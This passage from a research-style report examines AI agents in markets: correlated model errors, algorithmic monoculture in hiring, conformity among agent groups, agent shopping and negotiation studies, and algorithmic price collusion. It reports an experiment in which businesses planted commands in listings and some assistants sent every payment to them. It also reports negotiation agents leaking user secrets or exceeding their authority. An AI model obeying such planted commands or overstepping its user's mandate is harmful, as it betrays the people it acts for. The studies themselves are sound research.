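Some of this agreement may come from the questions. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and people would presumably choose them too. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct models look as if they had made the same error. But models also resemble one another on tasks without an answer key. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks are much more similar than different people's.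 They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that the code a model writes is less varied than the code it learned from, and that changing the prompt or the randomness setting did not restore the variety.

Forecasts allow a closer comparison with the formula, because their errors have a size and a direction. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the pairs, averaging 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters.

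Spiro's figure of 0.77 shouldn't go into the formula, because unforeseeable events raise it. Two people who each give a coin about a 50% chance of landing heads will both be about 50 percentage points too low if it lands heads and about 50 too high if it lands tails. Their errors correlate almost perfectly, even if they have nothing in common, because neither could foresee the toss. Spiro's data show more directly that the models' errors didn't average zero, since all three put the chance of "yes" too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

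In a human-agent collective, people might also adopt the models' errors. Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but he could not detect more movement than he would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. Metaculus users also forecast far better than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Someone who asks an agent which washing machine to buy may defer much more.

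The models in these studies are old by now, and those that Kim and colleagues name date from 2024 or earlier. They found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so the errors of today's models could be even more alike, but this is an extrapolation.

### A better algorithm that leads to worse hires

Correlation can do harm even when the shared model is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show this with two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm knows how much. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. Human evaluators at different firms err independently, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked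 candidate who is still available. Welfare is the total value of the people hired.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0. In the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Let each such pair divide the probability by 2 for an evaluator and by 2.15 for the algorithm. The algorithm is then slightly better, since it puts the best candidate first 59% of the time and an evaluator does so 57% of the time. A firm can expect to hire someone of the following value:

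| | Rival uses an evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an evaluator | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 6.17, instead of the 6.21 it would get if both used separate evaluators. The loss comes from cases in which the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, because then both firms miss her. With separate evaluators, one firm might still have spotted her. The best candidate goes unhired 12.9% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% when both use evaluators.

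Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the evaluators are, a more accurate algorithm with this effect exists if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be worth more on average than the second candidate on that list. A firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking.

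The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own evaluator, who can independently find good candidates the algorithm missed. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm would do equally well with either. But a firm with an evaluator does better if its rival also uses one, because the evaluator is now less accurate than the algorithm and so the rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore be better off with evaluators than with the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, yet both are still worse off when they both adopt it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can slow every driver down.

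The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are modest. One is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. An algorithm that is much more accurate than the evaluators raises welfare even if everyone uses it. In the Plackett-Luce model, a common model of rankings, sharing a ranking makes no difference. They also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of the same accuracy.

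The 2021 paper left open how large the loss can become. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds it for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) Welfare in equilibrium is at least half of the best that any choice of rankings could achieve, so the price of anarchy is at most 2. The result requires that no candidate has a negative value and that a ranking is always at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one.

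The proof compares the equilibrium with the best choice of rankings. If a firm would hire a person under the best choice, then in equilibrium either an earlier firm has already hired her or she is still free when the firm's turn comes.

1. Suppose the people whom earlier firms have already hired make up at least half of the best total. They all have jobs in the equilibrium too, so its welfare is at least half of the best.
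2. Suppose instead that the people who are still free make up more than half. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it would use under the best choice, and on average it would hire someone at least as good as the person still free. In equilibrium no firm gains by switching, so the firms together must already be getting at least half of the best total.

A guarantee that permits the loss of half the value is not very reassuring, but it does rule out a collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if some rankings are more likely to put two candidates in the wrong order than in the right one, the possible loss grows gradually with the size of this bias. The possible loss is unlimited only if the bias can be arbitrarily large.

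Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in simulated job markets, using real résumés and job descriptions and 20 language models as recruiters. Of the arrangements with language models, firms made the worst hires when they all used the same model. The best hires came when firms used the newest models from several companies. Those models make more similar errors than models picked at random, but for the firms, their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

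Applicants who found work did best under the single model, because those it rated highly received several offers and could take the one they liked most. Other applicants fared worse. In a separate test, each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had judged at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When every firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none, although some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

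### Agents that become alike

Agents that start out independent can also become alike by interacting. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 agents in a group, paired them at random, and had both members of each pair choose a letter from the same list. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five encounters and were not told they belonged to a group. With three of the four language models, the whole group still settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also settled on one.

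Groups settled on some letters more often than others. In one test the agents could choose only between Q and M. With all four models, agents that had no memory yet chose the two about equally often, but the groups settled on M more often. This happened because of how agents reacted to their experience. After trying both letters and failing to match each time, a Llama 3.1 agent went back to M 85% of the time if it had tried M first, but went back to Q only 45% of the time if it had tried Q first. A test of single agents with no history would not have revealed this preference. With a list of ten letters, agents on two of the four models had favourites from the start, so only with the other two models did a collective preference arise among agents without individual ones.

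De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied agents that do have leanings of their own, and found that a group can get stuck on the opposite opinion. They ran groups of 50 agents, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step they showed one agent the opinions of all the others and asked which opinion it supported. Let m be the lead of opinion A, meaning its supporters minus those of B, divided by the size of the group. The probability that the agent chooses A fits the curve

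P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their own leaning towards A.

When β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in a group that starts evenly split chooses A about 60% of the time, so the group moves towards A. If 95% start with B, an agent chooses A only about 4% of the time, and the group stays almost unanimous for B. The dividing line is about 40% initial support for A. With this β, the wrong consensus on B can last only if h is below about 0.27, and if β is 1 or less, it cannot last at all.

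De Marzo and colleagues estimated both numbers for each model and each pair of opinions. A lasting wrong consensus was possible for more than 60% of the pairs with the open model Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model, and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. But Gemma agents choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up supporting renewables, even when nearly all of them started out supporting fossil fuels. The agents saw only a list of opinions, so they had little besides the majority to base a choice on. Agents that could also check facts or prices might conform less.

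Larger groups don't necessarily reduce conformity. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports conformity rates between 55% and 65% in groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40 agents, with no trend by group size. This is weak evidence because the prompt told agents who privately disagreed to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

People influence one another too, as when traders follow the herd. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews experiments in which averaging people's separate judgements improved accuracy. Once people could see each other's judgements, their opinions became more similar, the group's error rose and people grew overconfident. The paper also reports that connected groups reliably reach a consensus, but it tracks the truth only if influence isn't concentrated in a few members. An economy in which a handful of models advise nearly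 everyone would not meet this condition.

### When every agent answers the same price

Agents can also act in unison because they all respond to the same signal, even if none of them makes a mistake or has contact with the others. This matters most where capacity is fixed, as it is on an electricity network. A hypothetical district has 1,000 homes, each with an electric car that needs three hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. The owners come home at a steady rate between 5 p.m. and 11 p.m. and plug in as soon as they arrive. From 8 p.m. to 11 p.m., 500 charging cars draw 3.5 megawatts. Cooking, heating and lights use another 1 megawatt, so the evening peak is 4.5 megawatts.

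The supplier then halves the price between midnight and 6 a.m., and every household gets an agent that charges the car as soon as power is cheap. At midnight all 1,000 cars start charging, and they draw 7 megawatts until 3 a.m. The peak now comes at night and is more than 50% higher than before. Yet every agent has cut its household's bill as far as it could, and no single household uses enough power to affect the peak much. If the supplier then raises the price between midnight and 3 a.m., all the cars will start at 3 a.m. instead.

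The remedy is to stagger the responses. Suppose each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to start at midnight or at 3 a.m. About 500 cars then charge in each half of the night, drawing 3.5 megawatts when the homes need little power for anything else. Because the tosses are independent, the number of cars that start at midnight will usually be within about 30 of 500. Power costs the same in both halves, so nobody pays more. Households are therefore easier to get to cooperate than drivers in Braess's network, where anyone who avoids the link has a slower trip.

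To choose at random, agents need a real source of randomness, such as a coin or a random number generator. Ashery and colleagues found that when agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A. If a thousand agents asked the same language model to pick a starting time at random, many of them might get the same answer.

### Where similarity helps

Similar agents have an advantage when they all need to make the same choice. People can drive on the left or on the right, as long as everyone picks the same side. Likewise, two agents that want to trade need a common format for orders and payments, and they will agree on one sooner if they already describe things in the same way.

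*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers partial evidence for this. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers paired group members at random. Both partners described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. The agents' first descriptions were already far more alike than people's. The researchers varied the share of agents and measured how similar all the descriptions in a group were at the end. Groups of people alone scored 0.695. With one agent in eight members, the score rose by 8% because the agents adapted to the people. It fell by 23% when a third of the members were agents and by 14.5% when half were, because neither side adapted fully to the other. It recovered to 0.725 when three quarters were agents.

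This recovery had a drawback for the people in the group, who had to adopt the agents' way of describing things. In groups where one member in eight was an agent, about 80% of the final expressions compared the shape to something real, such as a sitting rabbit. In groups where most members were agents, only 5% did, and the descriptions listed triangles and squares. Chen and colleagues argue that these geometric descriptions are harder for newcomers to adopt.

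The experiment varied the number of agents but not how similar they were, so it cannot isolate the effect of similarity. The score also depended on which model the agents used. When a third of the members were agents, replacing their model with a smaller, weaker one raised the score from 0.534 to 0.725.

Agents may therefore need to be alike in some respects and different in others. Agents that order coffee should agree on how to write an order, but each should judge for itself how much its household drinks. Hemmatian and colleagues review research on human groups, which also finds that differences help only up to a point. Groups whose members approach a problem differently can beat groups of abler but more similar people, until the friction between members outweighs the benefit of their extra ideas. Groups whose members are closely connected do best on easy problems because a good solution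 spreads quickly. On hard problems, where many solutions look good but few are, groups with fewer connections do better because their members keep trying different things.

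## What happens when agents buy and sell for people?

An agent that reorders coffee saves its household a few minutes a month, but one that finds a flat or haggles over a used car could save days. Economists use the term transaction costs for the effort of finding sellers, comparing offers, agreeing on terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs shape much of how an economy is organised, because a firm tends to do for itself whatever is too troublesome to buy. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents could do this work at very low cost.

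### The case for gains

People would use an agent to choose better than they could alone, or to choose about as well with much less effort. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread first where people already pay someone to act for them, as in property and recruitment. An agent could draw on records of millions of home sales to help a family that may buy only once a decade. People often settle to save time when they bargain, but an agent can hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. In January 2026, for example, it could start negotiating a rental for the summer of 2027.

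Some of the buyers' gains would be sellers' losses. Phone companies, for example, make money from customers whose contracts don't fit how they use their phones. An agent that predicted a customer's usage would pick a cheaper contract. Other gains would benefit both sides. If agents steered buyers to the products that suit them, firms would have more reason to make such products and less reason to spend money persuading people to buy others.

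Price differences between sellers largely persisted on the internet, although many economists had expected online comparison to narrow them. Easier search can even raise prices when products differ, because a buyer who has found exactly what she wants is less willing to switch to something cheaper. Agents that know buyers' tastes well could strengthen this effect.

### A simulated market with agents on both sides

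In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to measure how much of the possible gain agents achieve. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors, and a language model acts for each customer and business. A customer might want a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her assistant agent searches a directory of names and short descriptions, then messages the businesses' agents to ask about menus, prices and amenities. They reply with offers, and the assistant pays for one.

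A customer's gain from a purchase is V × F − P, where P is the price, F is 1 if the purchase meets all her requirements and 0 if it doesn't, and V is what a purchase that meets them all is worth to her. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 in total on average, V is $40. A customer who pays $20 for a meal then gains $20 if it meets all her requirements, but loses $20 if she wanted live music and the restaurant has none. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains over all customers.

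In one test, each assistant received the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, and welfare came close to the highest possible with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a more realistic test, the assistants wrote their own search queries and got back pages of ten results. Most of the commercial models did better than a customer who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and never asks about amenities, but they did not beat a customer who picks at random among the restaurants that meet every requirement.

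Longer lists of search results made the outcome worse. When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The market stayed the same size, so the experiment does not show what happens as a market grows. Welfare also falls by a larger percentage than the share of good purchases, because each bad purchase cancels out a good one. At average prices, a drop in complete matches from 90% to 64% cuts welfare by 65%. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its customers were no better off.

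Every model strongly favoured the first offer. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, and in many cases third offers almost never won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage at 10 to 30 times, although in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, it was 4.5 times. These ratios compare early offers with late ones, so they don't measure how often agents passed up better offers, and an agent that takes the first of several equal offers loses nothing. The danger is that businesses would compete on speed, because if speed decides who gets the order, a restaurant gains more from faster software than from lower prices or better food. A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together, although one would still have to come first on the list.

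Businesses could also deceive some models. Bansal and colleagues let businesses add invented awards, or commands addressed to the assistants, to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to a business that had planted a command. Developers have since released stronger models. The simulation also left out learning, so customers could not avoid restaurants that had disappointed them before.

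### A real market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded real people's belongings. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled with one another on the company's Slack, and the employees could not step in.

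Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each agent was equally likely to use Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the four markets was real, and all its agents used Opus. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met to hand over the goods. The interviews had lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought the person it represented the same snowboard he already owned.

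The evidence on stronger and weaker models comes mainly from the two mixed markets, whose deals nobody carried out. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for items that sold in more than one of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

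The other side loses whatever a better bargainer gains on the price. If the buyer and the seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the two estimated effects nearly cancel and the price rises by 23 cents. Each still has a reason to switch whatever the other does, so both could end up paying for a stronger model and trading at almost the old price. Stronger agents would raise welfare if they found good trades that weaker ones miss. The two extra deals don't show whether they do, because Opus agents may be taking deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

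Participants represented by Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Anthropic showed them both results without naming the models, and 17 preferred Opus's result while 11 preferred Haiku's. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The group is too small to show that people can't tell the difference, and they may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. But the disadvantage would be even harder to notice outside an experiment, because someone who sells a bike for $38 never finds out that it could have sold for $65.

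### How people's differences carry over

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice to colleagues. Those who asked for hard bargaining sold their goods for about $6 more, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for those asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sale prices or on the chance of a sale. By contrast, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a study of a large competition between negotiating agents, found that dominant agents claimed more of the value in the deals they reached and that warmth improved outcomes.

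Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found in *Agentic Interactions* that people's traits affect what their agents achieve. According to notes from a seminar on the paper, agents bargained over cars for the participants who had instructed them. The agents didn't know the participants' gender or personality, yet these traits explained a substantial part of the differences in outcomes, sometimes in the opposite direction from bargaining between people. The traits can only have affected the outcomes through the instructions. The ability to write good instructions, which Imas and colleagues call "machine fluency", varied a lot from person to person. According to the seminar notes, bad instructions set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while good ones gave much fuller guidance.

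In Project Deal, by contrast, Claude interviewed people and Anthropic turned their answers into each agent's instructions, which may have evened out differences in how well people write instructions. If so, a good interview would most help the people who write the worst ones.

An agent can also reach a deal and still serve its user badly. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) simulates tasks such as disputing a refund or selling a bicycle, and checks whether the agent keeps its user's secrets and stays within its authority. Across 17 openly available models, agents faithfully completed between 6% and 75% of tasks, depending on the model. The agents breached a duty to the user in 48% of the agreements they reached. A benchmark that counted only agreements would have recorded these breaches as successes.

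Firms can repeat such mistakes on a large scale. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automated bargaining lets a company negotiate with suppliers it could never afford to approach individually, and that both gains and systematic errors grow with the number of contracts. A purchasing agent that tends to concede too much would do so with every supplier it deals with, whereas a human buyer with the same fault affects only her own suppliers. The agent's errors would not cancel out.

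### Which products agents pick

In shops with fixed prices, an agent mainly chooses what to buy. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked three models to each pick one product for a typical person from a mock shop page with eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges.

They then fitted a standard model of choice. Each product gets a score u, and the probability that an agent picks it is eᵘ divided by the sum of eᵘ over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, and the price subtracts 1.623 × ln(price). Multiplying the price by m therefore lowers the score by 1.623 × ln(m), which cancels the advantage of the top row when ln(m) = 1.224/1.623, or when m is about 2.1. A seller who moves from the bottom row to the top could double the price and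 sell as much as before. The equivalent price increase is about 90% with GPT-4.1, but only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

All three models favoured the top row but differed in which columns they favoured. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. Shahidi and colleagues expect rational agents to be hard to influence through advertising and page design. The agents' response to the sponsored label fits this, but their responses to the badge and the top row don't. Telling the agents to ignore position or replacing the page with a plain list of data hardly reduced the effect of position.

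People also favour products near the top of a page, but when many shoppers use the same model, they all share its particular habits. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so sellers could suddenly lose customers without any change in their products or in what people wanted. The agents may have concentrated on a few products partly because of their instructions, since an agent told to shop for a typical person has no reason to vary its choices. Agents that knew more about the people they shopped for would probably spread their purchases more widely.

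The models in this experiment are now old, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still finds that agents strongly favour whatever they see first, which is known as primacy bias. It also finds that different models share part of their response to sellers' cues, so using several models would only partly cancel these errors. It is less certain whether shoppers see the same results in practice. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most studies send researchers' own questions straight to a model instead of testing the apps that consumers use.

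### When everyone applies everywhere

Making search easier for one person can create problems for others. AI has made it quick to write a tailored job application, and Shahidi and colleagues report that many firms now receive several times as many applications as in earlier years, a result they call congestion.

Suppose 100 people are looking for work and 100 firms each have one job. An application takes an evening to write, so each person applies only for the five jobs that suit her best. The average firm reads five applications, all from people keen on the job. Then agents reduce the work of applying to almost nothing, and everyone applies for 50 jobs. Each firm receives 50 applications but has time to read only ten. If it chooses them at random, on average only one is from someone who would have applied before, so the firm reads twice as many applications but finds a fifth as many keen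 applicants.

One applicant can't solve this by sending fewer applications. If she sends five while everyone else sends 50, she can expect firms to read one of hers and ten from each of the others. As on Braess's roads, each person's best choice makes things worse for others, and a charge can reduce the harm. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees or limits on posts and listings. A small fee per application would make people choose more carefully where to apply again, but it would be hardest on those with the least money. Firms could instead have agents read every application, but if the firms all use the same model, they may all reject the same people, as Kim and colleagues found in their simulated job markets.

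### Unlimited search with an imperfect picture

An agent can search widely only if it knows what to look for. A house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain to an agent. A buyer may care about the layout, the light, the neighbours, the journey to work and many other things. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, asks when an agent's wider search makes up for its errors about such preferences. Her main example is dating, where some platforms already use conversations between AI clones of their users to find good matches.

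In her model, each person is a point in a space with k dimensions, one for each trait. The person searching for a match is at the centre, and everyone else is spread evenly within a distance of 1. Closer people are better matches. The searcher can meet m people at random and choose the closest, or join a platform where everyone has a clone with their traits plus a random error in each. The platform matches the searcher with the person whose clone is closest to the searcher's clone.

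With one trait, the closest of the m people a user meets is at an average distance of 1/(m + 1) from her. A platform with unlimited members can find someone whose clone matches hers exactly, but that person's true distance from her is the difference between the two clones' errors. If each error has a standard deviation of 0.05, this distance averages about 0.056. Meeting 17 people gives an average distance of 1/18, which is slightly smaller. Liang proves that, for any number of traits, meeting some finite number of people gives a better match than an unlimited search by clones.

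With enough traits, meeting two people works better than searching through clones. When people differ in many ways, almost everyone is about equally different from the person searching, and the clone that looks closest does so mostly because of chance errors. In Liang's simulation, two meetings beat a search through 10,000 clones once there were about 150 traits.

The result is less damaging to agents than it sounds. Meeting two people gives a better match than the clones do, but it hardly improves on taking the first person. By Liang's formula, with 150 traits a random person is at an average distance of 0.993, and the closer of two people is at 0.990. The errors in the simulation are also large. Because everyone must be within a distance of 1, people differ on each of the 150 traits by a standard deviation of only about 0.08, while a clone's error on each trait is about 0.22. If the errors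 were half as large as the differences between people, an exact match between clones would mean a true distance of about 0.7, far closer than two meetings could offer, although finding one would take an impossibly large pool. Liang notes that better clones keep improving the match, while larger pools eventually stop doing so. Her result also doesn't apply if only a few traits matter, as when someone buys headphones.

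Developers build clones from interviews, writing samples and survey answers. *Who are you?* (2026) discusses how a model can match a population but get individuals wrong. Total demand could then look right even though many people got things they didn't want, as in the coffee example.

Liang models only one person's search, but her model can be extended to show effects on whole groups. Suppose a platform has a lot of data on half its members and little on the rest, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Accurate clones are more likely to match the searcher's own clone very closely, so the platform picks their owners more often. If the errors have standard deviations of 0.1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, and the searcher belongs to the first, her formula gives the first group 51% of the matches with 10 traits, 65% with 20 and 92% with 30. The searcher benefits because the platform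 represents these people more reliably. Members who keep their data private get fewer matches, and people may feel pressure to share more than they would like.

### How sellers respond

Sellers can tailor their product descriptions to the agents. Allouah and colleagues gave a language model the market shares of eight products and asked it to rewrite one description without inventing any features. The new description made a statistically significant difference to the product's market share in a quarter of the tests. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model, and one phone case gained 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the buyer. Any share that one product gains comes from the other seven, so much of the advantage might disappear if all the sellers did the same.

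A shop may want to keep outside agents away because they make it easier for its customers to buy elsewhere, and because serving their page requests costs money. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, report that platforms use tighter terms of service, lawsuits and robots.txt, a file that lists which pages visiting software may open. Blocking is difficult because an agent can run on its user's own computer and browse much as a person does. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, offers a service called pay-per-crawl that lets a site charge software for access instead of blocking it. The charge can cover the cost of the visits, but a dominant shop could also set high fees to discourage comparison.

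Many platforms offer shoppers the platform's own agent. It may have better data and work more smoothly than an outside agent, but it can also steer people towards what the platform wants to sell. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose an eBook. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random. Substantially more people chose a sponsored book when a chat assistant actively promoted it than when it was placed in search results. But when people could later swap their book for a dollar, the researchers found no significant sign that those persuaded by the assistant valued their books less.

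Sellers could also hide fees to make prices hard to compare, or charge each buyer a different price. In the headphone market, Ana gained $20 at the equilibrium price of $70. If the agents revealed the most their principals would pay, the seller could charge Ana her full $90 and still charge Ben $70. The same people would get the headphones and total welfare would not change, but the seller would get all of it. Personalised prices can help buyers too. If the seller had a third pair and knew that Carla would pay only $60, it might sell her the pair at that price. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to respond by withholding information, so buyers will need agents that can keep their information private.

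### How much agents buy in late 2026

The measured volume of agent purchases is still small. Stripe handled $20 million in agent orders over the Black Friday weekend of 2026, about one dollar for every 2,000 it handled in total over the same days a year earlier. The figure covers only one payment company and may miss purchases by agents that look like ordinary browsers to websites. Purchases that people make themselves after asking an AI for advice are a separate and probably much larger category.

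Larger figures often measure something other than purchases made by AI agents. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) cites an Adobe announcement that the holiday season brought in a record $257.8 billion online, with consumers "embracing generative AI tools". That total covers all online shopping, whether or not shoppers used AI. Other figures describe expectations, such as a Salesforce survey, cited by Allouah and colleagues, in which 75% of retailers said that AI agents would be essential by 2026.

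## Do agents that set prices learn to keep them high?

Sellers began delegating decisions to software before buyers did. In 2015, over a third of the vendors of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their prices, according to a count cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have since adopted generative AI for pricing, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024).

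A seller who charges too much normally loses customers to a cheaper one. Economists worry that competing firms' pricing programs could still settle on supracompetitive prices, which are higher than independent competition would produce. When sellers keep prices high like this without any agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

### Why a high price can last

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price in every round. If both choose high, each earns 10. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. If both choose low, each earns 5. If they play only one round, the low price earns a seller more whatever the other does, so both choose it and earn 5.

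Repetition can change this. Suppose each seller keeps the high price until someone undercuts, and then charges the low price in every later round. Undercutting now earns an extra 5 in this round and costs 5 in every round after it. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. The later losses are then worth

5δ + 5δ² + 5δ³ + … = 5δ/(1 − δ),

which is at least 5 if δ is at least ½. Sellers who value the next round's profit at half of this round's or more therefore gain nothing by undercutting, and the high price is an equilibrium. Charging the low price in every round is also an equilibrium, so the theory shows that high prices are possible without predicting them.

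The high price lasts only if both sellers are patient enough. If one has a δ of 0.3, undercutting costs it only about 2.1 in later profit, so it undercuts. The sellers also need to see each other's prices. If a price cut goes unnoticed for one round, the undercutter earns 15 twice, and δ must be at least about 0.71 for the high price to last.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs would find such an equilibrium on their own. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the present and future profit from charging price a when the two sellers' last prices were s. With 15 possible prices there are 225 combinations of last prices and 3,375 entries in all. After each round the program updates one entry:

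new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q for the new prices].

The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment. Suppose an entry is 100, the seller earns 10, the highest entry for the new prices is 110 and δ is 0.9. The bracket is then 10 + 0.9 × 110 = 109, and the entry rises to 101.35.

In each round, a program either charges the price with the highest entry or picks one at random to gather information. The chance of a random pick in round t is e^(−βt). With the main experiment's β, this is about 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million.

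In the simulated market, two sellers offer slightly different products that cost 1 to make, so the cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them. The one-round equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain

Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the profit in the one-round equilibrium and πᴹ the profit at the joint maximum. Over 1,000 sessions the programs reached an average Δ of 85%. In the example with profits of 5 and 10, that would mean earning 9.25 each.

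High prices could also mean that the programs had learned badly. Calvano and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with programs for which a threat of future punishment should not work. When they lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. Up to 12 percentage points of such a gain can arise because the 15 available prices do not include the exact competitive price. Programs with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains.

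In another test they let two programs settle on their prices, forced one to undercut for a single round, and then let both run as before. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. Undercutting was unprofitable more than 95% of the time and lowered the undercutter's profit by 3% to 4% on average. After a small forced cut, both programs charged even less than the forced price in the next round. This looks like punishment, because prices that were only drifting back to their old level would not fall further first.

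### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and it wrote plans and insights for itself to read in the next round. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents could not exchange messages.

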